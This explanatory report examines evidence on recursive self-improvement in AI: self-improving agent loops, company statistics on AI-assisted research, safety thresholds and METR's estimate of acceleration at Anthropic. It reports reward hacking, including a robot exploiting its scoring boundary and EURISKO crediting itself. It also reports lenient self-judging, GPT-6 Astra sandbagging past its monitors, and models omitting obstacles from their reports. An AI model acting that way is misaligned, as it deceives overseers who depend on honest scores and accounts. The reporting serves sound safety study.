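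However, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting in this run. To find out whether an improved agent could do the rewriting better, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They started two sets of runs from the version from step 47. That version did the rewriting in one set, and the engineers' agent did it in the other. Each set had three runs of 50 steps.

The average final grade was 0.780 when the improved agent did the rewriting and 0.782 when the engineers' agent did. The improved agent came close to its final grade in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but results varied too much between runs to draw a conclusion. Srikanth and colleagues say that more runs would be prohibitively expensive. An agent developed largely by software did about as well as one that took engineers two years, but the test doesn't show that the improvements had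 made the agent better at producing further improvements.

### Why gains level off or mislead

One limit is the language model itself. AIDE² changes only the scaffold, which can help a model use what it knows but can't supply missing knowledge. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *MetaRSI / RSI2* that if a model lacks competence in a whole field, no scaffold will create it. Some scaffold improvements also have diminishing returns. Once prompts are 50 times shorter, for example, shortening them further saves little.

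Changing a model's training can also bring diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, a system that revises its own training data. It gained 13.07 points on outside benchmarks in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when its scores fell on three of the seven benchmarks.

Another problem is overfitting, in which a system raises the score that guides it without improving as much at the real task. A-Evolve-Training shows this clearly:

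| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In round 3, the agents trained the model heavily on equation puzzles, which looked like its weak point. The internal score rose by nine points, but the leaderboard score rose by only one. The system then began looking for changes that might lower the internal score while improving the leaderboard score.

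Shi and colleagues consider this a discovery about the research process itself. It is a useful response to misleading evidence, and one that research agents often fail to make. But people had already told the system to trust the leaderboard over the internal test and to watch the gap between them. The result also comes from a single campaign. Because the system used the leaderboard to guide its search, even the final 0.86 may be slightly too high.

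Luck can also make a loop seem to improve. Suppose it tries 99 changes that have no real effect, and each score has independent random error. Counting the starting system's score as the first, the chance that the *i*-th score is the highest so far is 1/*i*, so the expected number of accepted changes is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. AIDE² accepted seven changes in its main run, and two and four in two others, an average of 4.3. The comparison is rough, because some proposals crashed and real errors aren't independent, but it means the number of accepted changes is weak evidence of progress.

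Luck could also explain part of the higher grade. In Chen and colleagues' model, the best of 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the first, even if all the systems are equally good. If a single agent's grades had a standard deviation of 0.03, luck alone would produce AIDE²'s whole gain of 0.075. The outside benchmarks are therefore much better evidence that the agent improved, though the version from step 47 did better than the final version on two of the four.

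Overfitting is a risk even with several layers of tests. In a robotics project that Chen and colleagues describe, the system accepted a change only after replays, trials in new scenes and a separate task. Yet the robot never completed its target task in 123 rounds. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary of what the scoring program counted as reaching the goal.

If a model trains on its own verdicts and rewards answers that only look right, such answers become more common, and the model may become even more willing to accept them. In one self-play study, the share of answers that the model's own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy on a hidden check stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted many of the wrong answers, so switching models wouldn't have solved the problem.

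Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese-language history of self-improving AI, describes a similar drift in Meta-Rewarding, a method in which a model judges its own answers and then judges those judgements. The second layer of judging gradually became biased towards high scores.

The history also describes EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in 1981 that could rewrite its own rules. One rule got a near-perfect usefulness score by listing itself as a discoverer whenever another rule found something.

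Developers can reduce this risk by checking each new judge against a fixed set of correct verdicts. The Red Queen Gödel Machine does this, but its proof-writing system still beat a human-designed one only when the panel included its own judge. Without that judge, its system scored 4.03 and the human-designed one scored 4.08. In Chen and colleagues' audit, 90 studies describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of these, 14 let the system change its evaluator, and eight of those 14 report no fixed outside reference.

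### A five-level scale

In September 2026, Duan and colleagues, a group of 35 Chinese researchers, proposed a five-level scale of self-improvement in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, as Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* notes. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes the levels:

| Level | What the AI does |
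|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
| 2 | Finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix them |
| 3 and 4 | Decides what the model learns next and how it adapts after release |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself |

Duan and colleagues sorted 491 papers on this scale and put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. The placements of the four systems below were inferred from the level descriptions, not made by Duan and colleagues. For comparison, the last row shows a system that its developers placed themselves, the loop for robot skills described in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026).

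| System | Level | Basis for the placement |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | 1 to 2 | Inferred: people choose the problem and the test, and the AI finds the solution |
| AIDE² | 2 | Inferred: the outer agent studies the results and decides what to rewrite |
| A-Evolve-Training | 3, with some of 5 | Inferred: it chooses the training data and revises its own search plan within fixed rules |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Part of 5 | Inferred: agents rewrite the code that does the rewriting, but not the search around it |
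| *Compile Once, Run Cheap* | 1 to 3 | The developers' own placement, which makes no claim to Level 5 |

Like other scales of autonomy, this one doesn't measure quality, so a system could redesign its improvement process, make it worse, and still be at Level 5. People could still set a Level 5 system's goals, protect its tests and veto its releases.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) uses another scale, based on evidence instead. The top level requires a revised improver to do better under controlled conditions. AIDE²'s inconclusive test would not meet that standard, however much of the work the system did alone.

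### What the improver tests have found

In their September 2026 survey, Wu and colleagues concluded that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones. They did not find that existing studies show unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. They consider the main constraints to be the quality of feedback, interactions between changes, and independent validation.

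Chen and colleagues' audit covers papers posted up to 17 October, more than two weeks after the survey. Of the 90 studies, 26 claimed to produce a better improver, and 23 of those reported a related comparison. Only four tested an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets. Without that test, the claim has no direct support, though this doesn't mean the system failed.

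The clearest positive result comes from Tan and colleagues' MetaRSI, which can change a model's training data, scaffold and parameters, and revise how it chooses between such changes. In the test, the original and updated versions of MetaRSI each worked on a copy of the same system. The updated version raised the score by 7.2 points, about 1.5 times the original's gain of 4.9. Tan and colleagues tested MetaRSI only on coding and on science questions with definite answers, where feedback is unusually reliable.

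The other three tests are less conclusive or narrower. Sivia, which learns how to update an agent's written skills, did better with its learned method than with its original one. MASS also found that the later version did better, but it relied partly on AI judges, and the system made no progress on two benchmarks with automatic tests. In STOP, a program that improves other programs was applied to itself, and this helped with GPT-4 but not with the weaker GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

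These results support the survey's claim that systems can become better improvers in limited settings. They don't show acceleration, which would require the advantage to keep growing over several generations. Two other studies compared several generations of improvers from the same starting point and found that later ones did better, but neither reported equal budgets, so the later improvers may have done better only because they used more resources. The survey and the audit cover only published studies, so they can't rule out stronger loops inside AI companies, where claims of acceleration rest on different evidence.

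## What AI companies report about AI in their own research

AI companies know how much code their agents write, how often staff have to correct the agents, and how useful researchers find them. Outsiders see only the figures that the companies choose to publish, many of which are based on ratings by the company's own model. Anthropic has published the most detail, much of it in *When AI builds itself*.

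### Code written by AI

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its production code. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic counts only the lines that its records attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the records have gaps and because other software generated some of the remaining lines. Its leaders have also estimated the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

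The eightfold rise since 2024 in merged lines per engineer is a poor measure of how much work people do. If Claude wrote 80% of the lines, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times as many lines as an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work, so they are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before. Much of that 20% is probably automatically generated or written by Claude without credit.

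The amount of code being written has also grown sharply outside AI companies. GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate. A company can therefore produce far more code without its research speeding up to match.

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By June 2025 the share had passed 30%, but he put the gain in engineering speed at about 10%. Today's agents are much more capable, so the 10% figure is out of date, but the gain is still limited by the time engineers spend deciding what to build and checking that it works.

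Claude's code also has to be good enough for other people to build on. Anthropic says it was somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, though its staff don't all agree. The company now also has Claude review every proposed code change. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, which matters because human review is already a bottleneck.

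### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it left out work they took on because AI had made it easier.

That extra work can be valuable, but it is hard to measure as time saved. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer supervising it estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. But if Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to it, Claude didn't save the company four years of work.

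Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold, partly because METR has found that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

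In other words, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken about 80. They overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their fourfold gain by the same factor, the real gain would be about 2.7-fold. There is no strong reason to expect the same factor, since the tools, people and tasks are all different, but the example shows how much a plausible bias could change the estimate.

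People make this mistake easily because a researcher who finishes an analysis with Claude in an afternoon has to guess how long it would have taken without it. Typing less may also make the work feel faster, even if they spend that time writing instructions and checking the results.

The 19% slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects developers' speed. In February 2026, METR published results from a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less, although neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made recruitment harder, and some withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

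### Work that Claude judged

Anthropic also measures how often Claude Code succeeds in real work sessions. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such session, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours. Anthropic says it would normally take two or three days.

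Another copy of Claude rated the sessions, counting a session as successful if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. A session can meet that standard even if the user overlooked a mistake, and language models are often lenient when they judge work by models like themselves. The set of tasks also isn't fixed, because engineers choose what to give Claude, and Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the success rate in the short term. A rise of 50 points is too large to dismiss, but the 76% is not the chance that Claude would succeed at a randomly chosen research problem.

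Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It searched research sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and found 129. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each what to do next. A separate Claude, with access to how the session turned out, then rated whether the model or the researcher suggested the better step. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

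Anthropic chose moments when a person had made a poor choice, so these percentages don't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the company's researchers. The company ran the same test on 127 moments when the person's next step was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results allow a rough estimate of how the models would do on an ordinary mix of decisions. If the person's choice is poor in a share *w* of cases, and the two rates apply to Mythos Preview, then:

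share of cases where the model's step is better = 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

This exceeds one half only if *w* is above about 0.68, so the model's suggestion would be better most of the time only if researchers went wrong in more than two-thirds of their decisions. A model whose suggestions are better less often can still be useful, because a researcher could ask for one at every step and take only the good ones, if the researcher can tell which those are.

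The 13-point improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, because each model was tested on the same moments. The improvement is about two standard errors, assuming the two results are independent. This is fairly good evidence that the models got better at choosing the next step, but the researchers had already chosen the problem.

### Experiments with a fixed goal

The largest figure Anthropic reports comes from a test it repeats with every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

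A computer does the timing, so the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion or anyone's memory. It is evidence that Claude now does better on this type of task than a person with a few hours to spend on it, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. The possible speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and Anthropic cautions against reading the number as a gain in real training. The same techniques may add very little to the company's main training code if engineers have already optimised it.

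Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a project on weak-to-strong supervision. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the base and reference scores in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing.

The agents also worked for much longer, a total of 800 hours, while two people working 40 hours each would have put in about 80. The comparison can't show that the agents had better ideas per experiment, though a company may not care about the extra hours, since it can run many agents at once and $18,000 is cheap by the standards of AI research. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so closing 97% of the gap in the experiment did not solve the problem that motivated it.

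### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers the company's AI research more broadly. It uses the Epoch AI scale from 0 to 5, on which Claude "leads" a task at level 4. In the fine-tuning example, a researcher might ask Claude to find out whether the order of the training examples matters. Claude would design and run most of the study, while the researcher supervised, made corrections and approved the result.

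By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Because level 4 is the cutoff, this share can rise faster than the underlying ability. For example, if 100 equally important tasks are all at level 3 and 26 of them move up to level 4, the share that Claude leads rises from zero to 26%, but the average level rises only from 3 to 3.26. Progress below the cutoff does not change the share.

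Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which may overstate Claude's abilities, especially by counting a person's essential corrections as minor. Independent raters could check a sample of the same tasks. By Amdahl's law, the remaining 74% could also limit how much the company's research speeds up overall.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that the agents needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

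The figure covers only successful attempts, so the share of all attempts that succeed without help must be lower. OpenAI later estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks. If they completed the longer tasks at the same rate and needed help with more than half of the ones they completed, they would finish fewer than 23% without help. An AI intern can be useful at that level, but someone has to be available to notice when it is stuck.

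Ramez Naam found that agents are improving more slowly at OpenAI's real tasks than on benchmarks. One possible reason is that researchers may give agents harder problems of the same length as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. OpenAI could test this by giving old and new models the same set of past requests.

OpenAI also has an internal benchmark called the RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. According to Huxiu, the index covers work such as debugging research systems, speeding up programs for AI chips and helping to improve another model. OpenAI has not published the full set of tasks, their weights or the formula that combines them, so the score can't be read as a success rate, much less as a measure of how far the models have come towards recursive self-improvement.

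In July, the company gave a more concrete example, saying that Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a short and fairly vague prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol found the training configurations, selected the GPUs and ran the post-training script. Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, later qualified the claim. Running a script with suitable settings is an important part of an engineer's job, but much of the research is working out what the script should do.

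Google has said less about how it measures such work. Huxiu reports Google's claim that long-running agents helped refine its next model, but gives no figure for their contribution. In a February 2025 memo to staff, Google co-founder Sergey Brin argued that AI would reach human-level general ability by improving itself, probably with a lot of human help at first. This prediction explains why the company values coding ability, but it is not evidence about current systems.

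### When a company counts AI research as dangerous

OpenAI and Anthropic both have safety policies that call for stronger precautions once AI can speed up AI research by a certain amount. OpenAI's definitions below come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's figure for "dramatic acceleration" comes from an earlier version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Threshold | What has to happen |
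|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automated. Evidence could be a superhuman research agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic, research acceleration | AI makes as much progress in one year as it made on average in two years between 2018 and 2024 |

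Anthropic measured this progress in effective computing power, which counts both additional hardware and more efficient methods. It estimated that this measure had grown about 35-fold a year. Two years of such growth in a single year would be a roughly 1,200-fold increase (35 × 35).

OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much a model helps people, so a model can reach it even if it can't complete the research loop alone. Anthropic's threshold depends on the speed of progress, which could fall far short of doubling even if every researcher at a company had an excellent assistant. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is therefore much more relevant to Anthropic's threshold than the number of lines of code Claude writes.

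OpenAI's Critical threshold comes closest to recursive self-improvement. The second form of evidence is easier to check than the first, but it would be available only after the company had already had several months of extremely fast progress.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that none of the three GPT-5.6 models, released in July, reached High in self-improvement. This included Sol, despite its score on the RSI Index and its work on Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as High. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach the threshold.

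OpenAI calls Astra the first such model that it has deployed externally, which leaves open whether an unreleased model got there earlier. The company used five tests, which thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why real OpenAI experiments failed, using their code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program for an OpenAI chip that runs faster than a reference version and gives the same output |
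| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already-trained model on a given task within a fixed budget |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model from competition data and make predictions on examples it has not seen |

OpenAI treats the first two as initial tests and the other three as a second stage. thezvi calls the improvement on NanoGPT a huge jump and sees it as an example of how quickly AI can go from slightly to very helpful on a task. But the task, like the NanoGPT speedrun, suits a broad search, so the gain may not carry over to other research.

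All five tests give the model a clear problem. The debugging test comes closest to measuring judgement, because the model has to decide which explanation fits the evidence, but OpenAI's researchers had already chosen and run the experiments. None of the tests requires the model to decide which experiment would be worth running next.

This is less of a weakness for the High threshold than it would be for Critical, because High is defined in terms of an engineer's help, and research engineers spend much of the day on problems like these. But the tests don't measure how much more OpenAI's researchers get done with Astra, so the company also has to rely on its experience using the model to conclude that Astra is as useful as a mid-career engineer. thezvi thinks the tests are good enough when combined with that experience, though not enough for a full picture.

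Sol was only slightly behind Astra, however, on a broader measure, OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A general capability score may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model crosses this threshold.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to evade them. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some biology tests. There is no comparable evidence for the self-improvement tests, but the possibility that a model is holding back makes a low score less reassuring than it used to be.

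OpenAI also found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. A researcher who supervises several agents has to rely on such reports to decide which results need checking. OpenAI lists corrupted research among the main risks at this level. A model could alter an evaluation or give a misleading account of an experiment, and the result might look like ordinary work. If the corrupted work got past both automated checks and human review, it could weaken the safety measures for later models.

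## An outside assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Companies choose which internal figures to publish, so it is valuable for outsiders to see unpublished data. METR had access to such data at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. In its report of 5 November, it concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI use probably caused most of the increase. This doesn't mean that AI does most of Anthropic's research or could do it alone.

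### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic had trained its models over the years, and figures on computing power, headcount, lines of code and spending on agents. They also read internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously, and interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews covered many topics but not the most sensitive ones, and Anthropic withheld a small amount of other information.

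METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose how much they depended on the removed material. In a text reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

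### How METR arrived at 1.9

No single benchmark can track progress over several years, because early models fail nearly all of its tasks and later ones solve nearly all of them. An index avoids this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how fast Anthropic's models had climbed it before and after October 2025:

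acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

If the models had gained 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9. METR's actual estimate is also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

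The ratio counts every point on the index as the same amount of progress. Fithian's analysis of METR's time horizons showed that this kind of assumption can fail, because gains are much easier to make in some parts of a scale than in others. If recent models were in a part of the AECI where gains are easier, they would seem to improve faster even if Anthropic's research had not sped up.

METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. Based on the public models alone, thezvi says,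 one could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress.

METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods and benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that almost every version still showed progress at around twice the earlier rate. The speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR says Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors, or may have tuned its models to the benchmarks less closely than they did.

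The difference matters for forecasting because a company that is catching up can speed up for a while by adopting methods others have already found, but this can't continue once it reaches the front. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, used public data to check the comparison with other companies. He had expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but says he came away convinced.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the test scores may show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. In the example above, if five of the 19 points came from such a jump, the remaining 14 would give a ratio of 1.4. Ord's point is a good reason not to assume that the rate since October 2025 will last. But if the earlier period also included jumps from larger training runs, removing only the latest one would make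 the ratio too low.

Most of the METR staff on the project think the true speed is about twice the historical rate, but METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times, and the team still disagrees substantially. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the benchmark scores are the main part of the evidence Anthropic let METR publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion.

### Why METR attributes most of the increase to AI

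METR had reasons to doubt that a large acceleration was possible. Research tends to have diminishing returns, and AI progress depends heavily on growing computing power. For Anthropic to speed up substantially, some other input would have to grow remarkably fast. Work done by AI could be that input, but METR first had to consider other explanations.

Computing power is the most obvious possible explanation, but METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic now uses much more compute to train models, but its use was already growing before October 2025. If training compute triples every year, for instance, that can explain steady progress, but only faster growth in compute could explain why progress becomes twice as fast.

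A hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could also have helped. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. But such causes would normally give a temporary boost, whereas AI's contribution has grown over time. Rodriguez reports that METR did not think the other causes could explain why the speed-up had lasted so long.

The published evidence for AI's role is mostly circumstantial. The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and many of Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their area. One said the company had found promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks."

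The timing is fairly weak evidence by itself. Anything that made Claude better would also lead staff to use it more, so AI use and model quality would rise together even if AI did little to speed up research. Specific accounts of how the company found a new method are more helpful, because they describe what AI contributed. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning on this question, so outsiders can't check whether METR considered every plausible alternative explanation.

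METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, though it stresses that this number is very uncertain. To see what it implies, suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before. The increase is then 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of it:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

On this reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR gives the 80% as a share of the acceleration, which fits this calculation most naturally. One could instead assume that AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects. The other causes alone would then raise the speed to 1.18, and AI would multiply that by 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. The choice between these readings matters much less than the uncertainty in the two estimates themselves:

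| Overall speed compared with before | AI causes half of the increase | AI causes 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.00 | 2.60 |

On the additive reading, the last two columns show how fast progress would be with only AI's part of the increase. Both columns are consistent with METR's more cautious statement that AI is likely responsible for a majority of the acceleration.

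With an overall speed of 1.9 times the baseline, AI accounts for 80% of the increase (0.72 of 0.9) but about 38% of Anthropic's current rate of progress (0.72 of 1.9). Staff already had some help from AI during the baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so the effect compared with a company that used no AI would be somewhat larger.

### Assistance, not autonomous research

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. However, METR saw early signs of autonomous work in several parts of the process and expects such work to play a larger role soon.

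The researcher who talked about trying ten ideas at once shows how a large speed-up is possible without autonomous research. Someone still has to think of the ideas and decide which results to pursue, but testing the ideas takes much less of that person's time. If most of the acceleration comes about this way, it is compatible with the weak research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found in agents.

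Staff gave much higher estimates of their own gains. In informal Slack polls in October, people using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort. It also noted that a gain for individuals is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

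The two figures need not conflict. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a share *f* of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/12)

This equals two when *f* is about 55%. So even if the 12-fold figure were accurate for the work AI helps with, the company as a whole might only double its speed.

People may also mean different things by "productive". In METR's (2026) survey of AI use, published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. But the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question. People may be using much of the extra speed to do work they would otherwise have considered not worth doing.

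In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raised a similar doubt about Anthropic's earlier fourfold estimate. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would make AI as useful as letting every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. This definition is demanding, but such a gain would matter most for Anthropic's overall speed.

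In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to avoid relying on staff estimates by using Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under several standard economic models, this implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. But Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, a company can double its researchers' output without doubling the speed at which its models improve.

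### Whether anything will slow it down

METR considered whether a shortage of algorithmic improvements, data, or computing power for training and experiments could hold back Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

The outside reviewer is not confident in this assessment because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which came closest to being a problem.

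Seeing no bottleneck also doesn't show that progress will accelerate. With enough data and computing power, Anthropic may be able to keep up its current pace, but it would speed up only if AI's contribution grew faster than the research got harder. METR thinks that contribution may be growing, since some of the growth rates it saw had recently risen. In June, Anthropic complained about human review, which METR's summary doesn't list among the limits. Human review could become a more important limit as AI produces more work for people to check.

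### How far to trust the estimate

The redactions are the main obstacle to checking METR's work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also said that METR reached its conclusions with complete independence and that he shares many of them, although he finds it hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

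His argument about competitors is reasonable, but it doesn't help readers judge the estimate. thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. Rodriguez also reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold estimate more seriously. But METR says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to fit it together. The redacted evidence may support METR's conclusion but still be far from conclusive.

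There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement. According to thezvi, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes, though AI companies give it free use of their models. But METR depends on those companies for access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

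Under a separate arrangement announced in October, six METR employees have roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks or incidents. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted information. This arrangement should make later assessments easier to judge, but it doesn't supply the evidence missing from this one.

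Another problem is that the AECI consists mostly of tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on these than on research that needs judgement. METR therefore limits its estimate to well-specified tasks and is less certain about broader ones.

The index can also miss real progress. METR notes that AI's scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even as models have begun to solve famous open problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi points out that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, equivalent to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it a wide range of skills. If so, the index would underrate the kind of model that could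 speed up research most.

Finally, Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which METR lists among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. In the earlier example, the models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards. If 13 points a year would have been normal for a company like Anthropic, the later rate is only about 1.5 times the normal one. The speed-up is smaller when measured relative to other companies, which gives this concern some support, but the difference could also reflect how companies tune their models to benchmarks.

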